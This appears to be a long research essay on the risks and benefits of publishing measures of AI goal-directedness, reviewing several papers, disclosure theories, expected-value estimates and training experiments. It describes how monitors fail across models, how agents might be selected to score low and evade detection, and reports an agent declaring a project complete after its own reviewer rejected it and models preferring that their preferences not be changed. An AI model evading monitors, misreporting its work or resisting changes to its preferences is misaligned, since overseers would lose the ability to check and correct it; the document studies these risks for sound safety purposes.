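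This result comes from a single model on a single task, and training might succeed where a line of encouragement failed. Still, a reader of the paper learns that the gap exists, that one obvious method, encouragement, did not close it, and how to check whether another method does. Everitt and colleagues also found more specific weaknesses. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement of blocks when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when they also had to work out which arrangement to build. Findings like these do save a developer some work, and Everitt and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

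### What the existing incentives show

Companies that sell AI agents want them to finish their tasks. Everitt and several of his co-authors work at Google DeepMind, so they are well placed to know what developers want. But their impact statement gives no evidence for its claim about incentives, and their experiments provide only a little.

Of the models Everitt and colleagues tested in March and April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed. Both came close to making full use of their abilities, and their developers had built them before the paper introduced GD. Ordinary development can therefore produce fairly goal-directed models without this metric, though the experiments cannot show whether the developers were aiming for goal-directedness. The results also leave out an important group, models that reason at length before they answer. Everitt and colleagues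 tried some, but these often made up the environment's responses, which made them hard to evaluate.

The metric could do harm even if the incentives are as strong as Everitt and colleagues believe, because an incentive to do something makes a tool for doing it more valuable. If no developer wanted more goal-directed models, publishing a way to train them would be safe, because nobody would use it. The developer with the most to gain from GD is one that badly wants persistent agents and cannot tell why its model keeps stopping before it finishes a task.

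The argument is stronger as a claim about timing. Developers who want such a metric will probably invent one before long, so publication only gives it to them sooner. Auditors also get it sooner, so whether publication does more harm than good depends on who makes better use of the extra time.

Developers may be quicker, because they can train a model on a new score, see whether customers prefer the result, and drop the score if they do not. Auditors have no such test, and Xu and Rivera point out that outside toy examples it is hard to establish which systems are goal-directed, so it is also hard to tell whether a measure is working. But developers need a published measure less than auditors do, because they can already see how often their agents finish a job and can train for that. An outside auditor who wants to know how strongly a model pursues its goals may have nothing else to use.

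The claim that someone would have invented the metric anyway is weaker when applied to bad actors. A criminal group may want a persistent agent as much as a company does, but is less likely to have researchers who could devise a way to measure persistence. If companies developed such metrics and kept them secret, the group might go without them for much longer. Publication could therefore help the group more than it helps a large developer, provided the group has a model to train and can break its task into parts it can score.

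Everitt and colleagues give training for greater autonomy as one reason their metric may be useful in their introduction, but describe it as the danger in their impact statement. Both can be true, because a more autonomous model may be better for a customer and worse for safety. But the paper suggests the very use that its impact statement warns about, and they do not take this into account when they compare the risk with what would happen "in the absence of our work".

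### Whether the benefit is larger

None of these papers estimates the size of the benefit or the risk, which is understandable because nobody knows how to put a number on either. A claim that the benefit outweighs the risk is therefore a statement of belief.

The benefit, like the harm, depends on several conditions. The measure has to be reliable, someone with access to the system has to run it, and they or somebody they report to must be able and willing to act on the result. A laboratory that learns that its new model is highly goal-directed and releases it anyway has not reduced the risk.

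The experiments give reasons to doubt that the measures are reliable enough yet. Xu and Rivera took computer-controlled taxis that had learned to pick up and deliver passengers, and changed 70 to 80 of each taxi's moves so that it got stuck in loops. The scores stayed roughly the same, although one would expect a taxi that drives in circles to score lower than one that reaches its destination. Further tests suggested that the classifiers had learned to detect how often a taxi stayed where it was, rather than how coherently it pursued anything. Xu and Rivera wonder whether the definition of coherence behind the test suited their purposes, but they count the result as evidence against their classifiers.

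They recommend adding goal-directedness to the evaluations that companies run on potentially dangerous models, but say in the same passage that substantial research must come first. Their impact statement describes the benefit without that condition.

Starace and Soule trained their classifiers on the behaviour of one language model, Llama 3.1-8B, and the classifiers were much less accurate when tested, without further training, on characters played by three other models. Accuracy for motivations fell from nearly 100 per cent to around 60 per cent, where guessing would give 25. For belief systems it fell from 34 per cent to between 11 and 22 per cent, where guessing would give 11. With the largest of the three models, the classifier put 99 per cent of the games in the same category. A monitor like this could fail without anyone noticing as soon as a company replaced the model it was trained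 on.

Everitt and colleagues have the most stable results of the group, with models ranking in roughly the same order on each task. But all their tasks involve stacking blocks, and they write that a test would ideally cover hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

These weaknesses reduce the risk as well as the benefit. A developer who trained a model to satisfy Xu and Rivera's taxi classifier might get a taxi that keeps moving without getting anywhere. The current measures probably give little help to anyone, whether their aims are good or bad. That is a decent reason to publish them, but it differs from the one in the impact statements, and it will stop applying if the measures improve.

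Some findings can help people make AI either safer or more dangerous. In their appendix on speculative impacts, Xu and Rivera suggest that developers might build a highly capable AI that is not goal-directed, perhaps by giving it dense feedback, meaning feedback on nearly everything it does. Such a system would have no goal of its own to protect, so it would have no reason to deceive the people training it. If this is right, it is valuable to know, but it also implies that someone who wants a more goal-directed system should give it sparse feedback. Xu and Rivera discuss only the safety use, though the omission may matter little in practice because developers already train models in a similar way.

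*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compared a model's moves through a maze with the map of the maze that researchers had read from its internal activity. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate. This suggests that in those cases the model was trying to reach the goal but had a poor idea of where things were. The finding helps anyone who wants to judge the model fairly. It would also show a developer that the model's grasp of its surroundings needs work, rather than its persistence. That makes it a possible capability externality, an unintended gain in general ability that comes from safety research.

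The paper also contains evidence that the danger is limited. The researchers could change the model's behaviour through its internal activity only by altering every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Being able to read a model's plans therefore does not make them easy to control. The impact statement could have weighed these two findings against each other in a few lines. It does not mention misuse, so readers cannot tell whether the researchers considered it and found little to worry about, or did not consider it.

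### Many small additions

Even if every author in this field is right that their paper adds only a little risk, the field as a whole could add a lot. If each of twenty papers reduced the work needed to build a dangerous system by 3 per cent, together they would reduce it by 46 per cent (1 − 0.97²⁰).

The figures are invented, but research does build up in this way. MacDermott and colleagues adapted a framework for predicting purposeful behaviour that others had published over a decade earlier. They took their test environment from one free software library and the starting point for their algorithm from another. Each of those earlier contributions probably looked harmless, and may well have been. But MEG would have taken longer to develop without them, and it will speed up somebody else's work in turn.

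The calculation can also exaggerate the danger, because it assumes that each paper saves a different part of the work. Competing definitions of goal-directedness overlap, and someone who wants to train on a score needs only one of them. When a better measure appears, the older ones add almost nothing. The benefits of publishing also accumulate. Twenty papers may take auditors from a measure that fails on a circling taxi to one that a regulator could rely on. The accumulation of small risks is therefore not in itself a reason to stop publishing.

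One reason not to assess papers only one at a time is that this can miss the harm they cause together. Suppose two groups independently publish the same dangerous idea within a few months of each other. Each can truthfully say that its own paper made almost no difference, because the idea would have come out anyway. But if neither had published, the idea would have stayed unknown for longer, and neither assessment counts the harm from its coming out sooner.

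A milder form of this may happen with agency measures. Xu and Rivera's paper appeared soon after MacDermott and colleagues had theirs accepted, and each group could point to the other. As more measures are published, "others have already published this" becomes a better argument for every new paper, partly because earlier authors relied on similar arguments.

A single group can avoid the problem by considering its work as a whole. Tom Everitt, for example, co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, the MEG paper and the GD paper, so it would be more useful for him to ask what would happen without all three than without any one of them. The answer might still favour publication, since the three measures could be more useful to auditors than to anyone else. But each impact statement covers only its own paper, and none covers the effect of encouraging others to work on the subject, although Xu and Rivera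 recommend that more researchers do so.

### The decision to withhold code

Starace and Soule release their paper but withhold the training code. They believe this lets honest researchers replicate the work while making direct misuse harder. They also ask researchers who extend their methods to make a similar assessment before releasing any tools. The other statements do not discuss whether to publish the code separately from the paper, although three of the four papers link to a code repository.

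The decision probably achieves little. The danger that Starace and Soule describe comes mainly from knowing what behavioural monitoring fails to detect. The paper reports this in detail, so readers can learn it without the code.

Rebuilding the tools would take some effort, but not much. The main classifier has only 21 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for the language model that played the characters, and the paper describes its structure. Someone able to train a dangerous agent could probably write the missing code, perhaps with a coding assistant. Withholding the code would mostly stop people with little skill, who are less likely to have an agent that needs to evade anything.

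The best argument for withholding the code comes from the tests on other language models. A classifier trained on one model worked badly on the rest, so a finished classifier would be of little use to somebody with a different system. They would have to train a new one, and the training code would save them time. The code was therefore a sensible choice if Starace and Soule were going to withhold only one thing.

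However, people who want to build monitors need the code for the same reason. An auditor checking a new model also has to train a new classifier, and now has to write the code first. Outside researchers will also find it harder to confirm the results. Starace and Soule do not measure how much work they have saved auditors or added for evaders, so their claim that withholding the code raises the barrier to misuse is as much an assertion as the other papers' claims that publication is safe. An advantage of withholding the code is that they can still release it later if the danger turns out to be small, whereas nobody can take back a public repository that others have copied.

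### How far to trust authors' own assessments

Authors have advantages in judging their own work because they know what the method can do, where it fails, and which results they could not get. MacDermott and colleagues are frank about how MEG can mislead, and readers know about the taxis only because Xu and Rivera described them in an appendix.

But every impact statement in a published paper was written by people who decided to publish. Researchers who conclude that their measure is too dangerous will withhold some or all of it, and the public rarely sees their reasoning. If authors publish only once they are convinced the risk is acceptable, their papers will contain that verdict whether it is right or wrong, so agreement among several papers is very weak evidence that it is right. The verdicts also aren't independent, since Everitt helped write two of them and authors in this small field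 read and cite one another.

The authors also have a personal interest in the answer. A paper advances a career, and a researcher who has spent a year on a measure will find it hard to conclude that nobody should see it. None of these statements shows any sign of bad faith, but the pressure would affect honest people too, mainly by making them stop assessing the risk once they had found one plausible reason to go ahead.

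Consistent with this, the papers cover technical questions more thoroughly than social ones. MacDermott and colleagues discuss five technical limitations of MEG, several with examples, but address misuse in only two sentences. They cite other work to show that measuring goal-directedness is important for evaluations and governance, but none to support the claim that bad actors gain little. Everitt and colleagues cite more than a dozen works in their introduction on why goal-directedness matters, but none in their impact statement.

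The statements also tend to consider only the most obvious misuse, which is training a system to score higher. A company might instead want a low score, so that its product looks safe. MEG depends on which variables the evaluator includes, so a company that ran its own evaluation could choose the ones that gave the most reassuring result. MacDermott and colleagues describe this dependence clearly, but treat it as a source of honest error. Their impact statement doesn't mention this kind of deliberate manipulation, and neither do those of Everitt and colleagues or Xu and Rivera. It may be more likely than the misuse they do discuss, because a company has both a motive and control over the test.

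For these reasons, an impact statement is more useful as a list of the dangers its authors thought of than as evidence of how large those dangers are. Readers can test a statement against the rest of the paper only if it gives an argument and not just a belief. Sometimes the argument turns out to be stronger than its authors made it, as it does for MEG with a known goal.

Authors could often do better with the tools they already have. Everitt and colleagues write that their evaluation framework also works on fine-tuned models (models given further training). Someone could train one copy of a small model on ordinary task rewards, train another with the help of the GD score, and see which made fuller use of its abilities on new tasks. If the two did equally well, the authors could report that their metric gives developers little new help. If the second did better, they would know roughly how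 much the metric helps and could take that into account before releasing the next version.

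## Theories of when publishing helps attackers more than defenders

Attackers and defenders can both read a published measure. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines which side gains more.

### The factors on each side

Shevlane and Dafoe first consider whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. If not, the effect depends on whether attackers would read and understand the work, and how much else they would need to use it. Some defensive knowledge also helps attackers directly. A detector's design, for example, can show them how to evade it.

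The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply its knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". The range depends on what is published. A strong insight helps highly capable people who could not quite have reached it alone, code helps less capable people who could not have written it, and a trained model helps people who cannot afford to train one.

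Defenders also gain less if they would have had the knowledge anyway or cannot apply it. Their gain also depends on how many people would start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to spread.

In computer security, these factors often favour publication. Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker before publishing. The maker can often write a fix within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers may well have found the flaw anyway, because finding a software flaw is usually easier than making a scientific discovery.

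Defence can be much harder in some fields than in others. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Plans for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge help a country build a bomb without helping its neighbour shelter from one.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that many misuses of AI are also hard to defend against because they exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software update cannot change people's habit of recognising one another by voice. They therefore warn against copying the disclosure norms of computer security into AI, and tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. But they did not measure any cases, and they deliberately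 left out the other benefits of publishing, so their conclusion supports examining each kind of research rather than general secrecy.

### Who could use an agency measure, and how fast

The people best able to train on an agency measure could probably have devised one themselves. MacDermott and colleagues cite a 2018 method by Orseau and others for estimating whether an observed system is an agent or "just a device", and Oesterheld's 2016 work on a related idea. A large AI company or a well-funded state programme could presumably have built on the same literature.

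A small criminal group probably could not invent MEG itself, but it would also struggle to compute MEG for a real model, so MEG's Goldilocks zone contains few people who could do harm with it. GD's zone is wider because it includes any team that can fine-tune an open-weight model and write scored subtasks. Many start-ups and university groups could do that, and some criminal groups might.

A bad actor could also use a measure of agency to avoid detection. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. When its creators filtered out the articles that their detector recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many of them. Someone could similarly train many agents and keep the capable ones that score low on goal-directedness.

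But few bad actors would need to do this, because they have no reason to have their systems audited. A company that fine-tunes models for customers could test each one before handing it over, but nobody would test a model that a criminal group trained on its own computers. Publishing an agency measure therefore does little to defend against the bad actors it might help.

Measuring agency aids defense mostly by helping ordinary developers, who might otherwise release a strongly goal-directed system by mistake. Shevlane and Dafoe designed their framework for deliberate misuse, though they suggest in an appendix that it could also apply to negligence. Anyone who uses the framework without that extension will find little benefit in an agency measure, however accurate it is.

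Publication matters more to outside auditors than to large companies. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that when the defender is a company such as Facebook, it employs many AI researchers and may discover the relevant insight itself. With agency measures, the company may also be the source of the danger, and the defenders may be regulators or auditors with far fewer researchers.

These defenders are also likely to be slower than developers, who can train on a score before anyone has shown that it is a valid measure. When an auditor finds a problem, there is no equivalent of a software patch. The developer can withhold the model, restrict what it can do, or retrain it to pursue goals less strongly, and has to test the next model again.

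### Whether it matters that others will publish

Shevlane and Dafoe exclude two arguments that researchers sometimes use to defend a risky paper: that another group will soon publish the same thing, and that the paper adds little to the existing literature. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make, which would stop two groups from each using the other as an excuse.

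This is a good rule for unpublished papers, because a field can still decide what to do about them, but it is less convincing for knowledge that is already public. Textbooks on reinforcement learning would still be available if MEG were withheld, so MacDermott and colleagues can reasonably count ordinary reward training as something bad actors already have.

The rule also works better for a conference or a funder than for a single group. If a group withholds a paper while its rivals publish, it loses the paper's benefits and prevents very little harm.

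Even when every group means well, the most optimistic one may decide for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why. Suppose that five groups have discovered the same measure and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group independently has a 0.1 chance of misjudging the release as safe, and publishes if it does. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is

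1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Here p is each group's chance of error and N is the number of groups. The chance that at least one group errs is 65 per cent with ten groups and 88 per cent with twenty, even though no group is more careless.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the groups could share their reasoning, demand stronger evidence of benefit before acting alone, or defer to a collective decision. If the five groups in the example took a majority vote, at least three would have to make the mistake, and the chance of that is below 1 per cent.

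Each group could also set a higher bar for acting, without communicating with the others. In one version of the model, the true values of possible projects and the errors in the groups' estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. When two groups could act, each should go ahead only if it estimates the value at more than 0.54. With four groups, the bar rises to 1.

These figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful release would be 10 per cent instead of 41, but a vote would no longer help, because the majority would also be wrong 10 per cent of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a blog post critical of the idea, similarly objects that a majority who all got their opinion from one guru should not count as many separate judges. Research on agency measures is a small, closely connected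 field, so its groups probably share some of their mistakes but not all.

A more basic objection is that progress often depends on people who ignore the majority. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. They reply that we may remember such people's successes better than their failures. They also accept that a strong bias against acting alone could cancel out the curse, but suspect that this bias has weakened in science, where prizes go to whoever is first. According to the blog post, however, people who defy the majority still risk lawsuits and lose funding and promotions.

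Bostrom and colleagues seem closer to the truth about academic work on agency measures, since academics build careers by publishing. Inside a company that wants to protect its methods, researchers may be under pressure not to publish. The curse is a problem only when publication does more harm than good. When publication does more good, it helps to have several groups able to publish, because only one of them has to.

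### Ideas, data and where to look

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies the ways true information can cause harm or help someone cause it. Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, create a data hazard. A general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, creates an idea hazard if a skilled person can work out the details. Pointing to an especially potent possibility among many that are already known creates an attention hazard, because it saves an adversary the trouble of searching.

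The definition of an agency measure is an idea, and a reader with the right training could write the code for it. A code repository is closer to data because it supplies the details. But the code for GD is much less dangerous than a pathogen's genome. Unless someone writes harmful tasks for it, the code only scores how well a model stacks blocks.

For GD, the attention hazard may be the largest of the three, because the finding that many models underuse their abilities draws the attention of developers and bad actors to training for persistence. An impact statement that mentions misuse also draws attention, but it reveals little, because training on a score is an obvious thing to try.

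Bostrom also classifies hazards by their effects. An enemy hazard strengthens a particular adversary, while a development hazard comes from progress that could lead to accidents or to abuse by many kinds of people. An agency measure fits the second description better, so hiding it from known criminals would address only a small part of the danger, since a careless company could cause harm with its own measure.

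Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing rather than impose secrecy, because the information's benefits far outweigh its risks. Clumsy suppression can also backfire, since an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may decide it is valuable.

His definition covers only true information, so it leaves out the harm that an inaccurate agency measure could do. A measure that wrongly gives a dangerous system a low score may reassure an auditor who would otherwise have looked more closely.

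### The order of discoveries, and capability externalities

Even if a measure will eventually become public, what becomes public first may matter. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues propose that governments and funders speed up technologies that reduce a risk and delay those that increase it. To do this, governments and funders must foresee a technology's effects and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible.

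Influencing when an agency measure arrives would be difficult. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* reviews past attempts to ban or control technologies. They tended to succeed when the technology needed large, visible facilities, when few people wanted it, or when one authority could make and enforce the decision, and to fail when people could develop it cheaply and out of sight. In the 1990s, for example, the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but algorithms and code were too easy to move across borders. An agency measure is also a formula and some code, so withholding it would at best delay its spread.

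Researchers have more control over what they work on next. They could test whether a measure detects goal-directed systems before looking for efficient ways to train on it, or study how to lower a model's score before studying how to raise it. This order would help only if progress on the first task did not immediately bring progress on the second.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls this problem "capability externalities". A researcher may raise a model's score on a safety test by making the model more capable in general, which can make it either safer or more dangerous. Training a model on human preferences is an example, since people prefer cleverer models. The paper recommends that researchers measure both the improvement in safety and the effect on general capability, using indicators of capability such as image classification accuracy or Atari scores.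 Cautious researchers should look for methods that improve safety with almost no effect on capability.

Improvements in safety are often hard to separate from gains in general capability. A model that plans further ahead can achieve more difficult goals, but it may also be more careful to avoid irreversible mistakes. Truthfulness depends partly on accuracy, which is a general capability, and partly on honesty, which need not be one.

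Hendrycks and Mazeika answer with data on anomaly detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike those a model was trained on. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this task, but some methods improve it without much improving accuracy. This shows that the two can sometimes be separated in a field with accepted tests for both, but there is no accepted test for agency.

Goal-directedness may be impossible to separate from general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika count the ability to make a sequence of decisions as a general capability, so training that made a model better at finishing long tasks would count as a gain in both.

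The good and bad uses of a measure are easier to separate. Researchers can test how accurately the measure identifies goal-directed systems and how much a model improves when it is trained against the measure's score. A measure that took a day to run would still be useful for a single check before release, but almost useless for training, which needs thousands of scores. Researchers choosing between two equally accurate measures could publish the slower one.

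### An expected-value comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose every dangerous system that someone releases does 100 units of harm, and a new measure has a 20 per cent chance of working on real models.

If the measure works, auditors who use it prevent one dangerous release on average, but developers who train on it release an additional 0.4 dangerous systems. Twenty groups of bad actors also use it, and each group's chance of success rises by half a percentage point, which adds 0.1 systems. If the measure does not work, it doesn't help anyone train a system, but it falsely reassures some auditors, who let through an additional 0.05 dangerous systems.

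Value if it works = 100 − 40 − 10 = 50

Value if it does not work = −5

Expected value of publishing = 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 5 = 6

The result is positive, so publishing is better than keeping the measure secret. The table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others fixed, to reverse that conclusion.

| Input | Assumed value | Publishing does net harm if the value is |
|---|---|---|
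| Dangerous releases that auditors prevent | 1 | below 0.7 |
| Extra dangerous systems from developers | 0.4 | above 0.7 |
| Rise in each bad actor's chance of success | 0.5 percentage points | above 2 percentage points |
| Harm from a bad actor's system | 100 units | above 400 units |
| Chance that the measure works | 20% | below about 9% |
| Extra releases because of false reassurance | 0.05 | above 0.125 |

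The conclusion that publishing does more good than harm depends most on how many dangerous releases auditors prevent with the measure. Publishing would do net harm if they prevented a third fewer, or if it helped bad actors four times as much. But a system built to do damage could easily be more than four times as harmful as one released by mistake, and that alone would reverse the conclusion.

The chance that the measure works affects whether publishing does more harm than good only because a measure that fails can falsely reassure people. Without that risk, a failed measure would be useless to everyone, so a lower chance of success would reduce the benefits and harms in the same proportion.

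Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing all the ways of disclosing a result, including sharing it with only some people. Suppose the researchers give the measure only to trusted auditors. If it works, the auditors prevent 0.8 dangerous releases, leaks to developers add 0.1 dangerous systems, and bad actors gain nothing. The expected value is 0.2 × (80 − 10) − 0.8 × 5 = 10, higher than the 6 from full publication.

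However, fewer people would then look for mistakes in the measure. If this halved the chance that the measure works, the expected value would be 0.1 × 70 − 0.9 × 5 = 2.5, and full publication would be better. Whether to restrict a measure therefore depends partly on how much outside criticism would improve it.

### The case for openness

Research on agency measures has already benefited from such criticism. Everitt and colleagues proposed GD to correct a flaw they saw in earlier scores, and Rajcic and Søgaard then challenged the whole approach. If a company had kept MEG to itself, its staff might have noticed the same problems, but they would have had less reason to look for them, and nobody outside the company could have checked.

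Others may be unable to check a paper's results even when its code is public. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Developers had released code for 83 per cent of the systems, but had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result for only 38 per cent. Researchers who publish agency measures could easily make the same omission. Releasing the full records would probably help people checking a measure more than bad actors training AI on it, because the bad actors don't need to reproduce old experiments exactly.

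Independent evaluators also need a public method. If only the developer knows how a score works, an outside evaluator has to take the developer's word for what a low score means. A public method lets the evaluator choose different variables, try other goals and compare models from competing companies. But publishing the method does not give evaluators access to the models. If they lack that access, a company could still benefit from the published measure while nobody outside could use it to examine the company's most capable systems.

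Secrecy also gives power to people who hold secrets. Bostrom warns that policies to restrict information have often served special interests, and cites Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that access to secrets is the main source of power for many insiders. Shevlane and Dafoe, despite their doubts about publication, value openness because it lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on and hold them to account.

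Large AI companies could develop agency measures without any help from published research. If everyone else held back from publishing, these companies could still use private measures to train more persistent agents, and regulators would have no public measure for testing those agents. A rule against publication would therefore restrain the researchers least able to build a dangerous system, but do little to restrain these companies.

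## Experiments on training for a measured trait and on uplift

Whether publishing an agency measure does more harm than good depends on how much it helps bad actors and how much it helps people trying to prevent harm. Experiments can estimate part of this. Researchers can measure a trait in a model and then try to increase it, which tests whether the measure is useful as a training target. They can also give a tool to only some participants and compare how well the two groups do a task that resembles a harmful one.

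### Finding unused ability

Everitt and colleagues measured goal-directedness in eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They gave each model four tasks with three, four or five blocks, and separately tested the abilities each task requires.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a block's height |
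| Cognitive effort | Work out from given heights how to split the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, then build the towers | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same, but measure the heights first | All of the above |

Each block is 5 to 10 centimetres tall, and a measurement is typically off by about a tenth of the block's height. For an 8-centimetre block, one measurement is off by about 0.8 centimetres, while the average of sixteen is off by about 0.2. A model that measures each block only once misses accuracy it could gain with very little effort. In the plan-and-execute task, the researchers also replaced one action in five with a random one and added an unrelated Wikipedia passage to one update in five.

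The researchers ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask. Several models made full use of their abilities when they only had to think about arrangements. No model clearly did so when it had to measure the blocks first, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that their results are inconclusive. The longer text in the larger tasks did not explain the shortfall.

Two simpler tests of persistence ranked the models in a similar order, with some exceptions among the Gemini models. In one, a model had to build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell down partway through, and the model could start again or give up. The other counted how many measurements a model took before it settled on a height. That count would make a poor training target, because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, which looks like persistence. Training for a high count could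 easily produce more of these loops.

Everitt and colleagues did not test whether GD helps anyone close the gap it reveals. They tried only the line of encouragement and left fine-tuning to future work.

Their models are also old, with several dating from 2024 and none newer than early 2025. But more recent agents still leave resources unused. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which two agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each had six days and $3,000 of credit to answer a research question. One spent just over a third of its credit and the other 40 per cent. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again.

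The agents stopped early, but that may not mean their goal-directedness (GD) was low. Kirgis and colleagues believe that more time would have produced a longer paper with the same faults. If they are right, the agents had little unused ability, and their GD would have been high. When they repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent all its credit in just over two days and still produced a paper with much the same faults. A developer who sees only that an agent stopped early can't tell whether it gave up or could not have done any better. Measuring GD could distinguish the two, but only if someone could estimate what the agent was capable of, which is much harder for a research project than for a tower of blocks.

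### Reading goals and plans inside a model

A developer might prefer to train on a model's internal signs of a goal, since behaviour can mislead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports how well researchers could read such signs in GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through mazes of 7 to 15 squares a side.

The researchers trained small networks, called probes, to identify what was in each square from the model's internal activity. The best kind of probe was right about roughly 70 per cent of squares. Its best guess at the goal's position was on average less than two squares off, even in the largest mazes. Another probe predicted the model's moves. Just before the model announced its first move, the probe got that move right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. At best, it predicted five moves in a row correctly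 in about 7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

They then tried to change the model's moves. They made altered versions of the mazes, with the goal or the model's own position moved, and replaced the model's internal activity on one version with its activity from the other. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the description of the maze or immediately before the move. Overwriting everything the model has computed about a maze is close to showing it a different maze, so this is a weak method for giving a model a new goal.

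These were preliminary tests, and they say little about training. Swapping activity leaves the model's parameters alone, while fine-tuning can adjust all of them.

The researchers also added a key that opened nothing to the mazes. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If someone trained this model to pursue goals more strongly, it might also pursue things that only resemble goals, which would make it less reliable for both good and bad purposes.

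### Measuring preferences, then rewriting them

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) both measured and changed models' stated preferences. This is a different trait from how hard a model tries to get what it prefers.

The researchers gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent, and asked which they would rather see. They put each pair in both orders, because the order can affect the answer. They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices:

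P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

P(x ≻ y) is the probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y. μ is an outcome's average utility, and σ² is the variance of that utility across occasions. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1.5 and y has 0.5, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent.

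The formula predicted choices better in larger models, which also contradicted themselves less. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes were circular, meaning that the model preferred the first outcome to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

To set a target for changing a model's preferences, the researchers had language models play the members of a citizens' assembly, with profiles drawn from US census data, and recorded which outcomes the members preferred. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to give the same answers. On test questions, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

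This experiment partly supports MacDermott and colleagues' claim that bad actors can already train systems towards harmful goals. Someone with the same open-weight model could replace the assembly's answers with those of a character who wants power, and train the model in the same way. The support is only partial because the training changed the preferences the model stated, and stating a preference for power is very different from being able to seize it.

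The training also did not make the model pursue its preferences more consistently. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, and checked how often it picked the option it had given the highest utility. It did so 36.6 per cent of the time before the training and 30.0 per cent after. They took this as a sign that the training mostly preserved the link between preferences and choices. That is a fair reading, but the training would not have helped someone who wanted a more goal-directed model.

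The measure may have contributed little to the change. The fine-tuning used the assembly's answers to the preference questions, not the utilities the researchers calculated from such answers. Anyone could write questions like these without knowing the formula. The researchers would have had to compare their method with one that didn't use the formula to find out whether it helps.

### Traits that rise with general capability

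If a trait grows as models become more capable, developers will increase it whether or not anyone measures it. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested a similar idea by comparing safety benchmark scores with general capability across dozens of models. Many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with both capability and the amount of computation used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

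The models in that analysis are now at least two years old, but the finding still influences the field. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) cite it as one reason to study what people can do with a model as well as how the model scores.

Some traits related to agency also seem to rise with capability. Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a general knowledge test had more coherent preferences. These models also had a stronger preference against future changes to their preferences, but a weaker preference for outcomes that would give an AI coercive power. Someone who wants a model with coherent preferences can download a more capable one, so a measure of coherence would give them little extra help.

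GD may be different, because Everitt and colleagues saw no strong relationship between a model's GD and its performance on the tasks. A better model will not necessarily use more of its ability. If a score is independent of capability, an auditor can learn something from it that ordinary benchmarks don't show, but a developer can also improve it separately. However, the study covered only eight models, so it could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

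### How an uplift trial works

Experiments on models alone cannot show how much a tool helps a person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much LLMs help novices in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together model how someone might make a virus from its genetic sequence.

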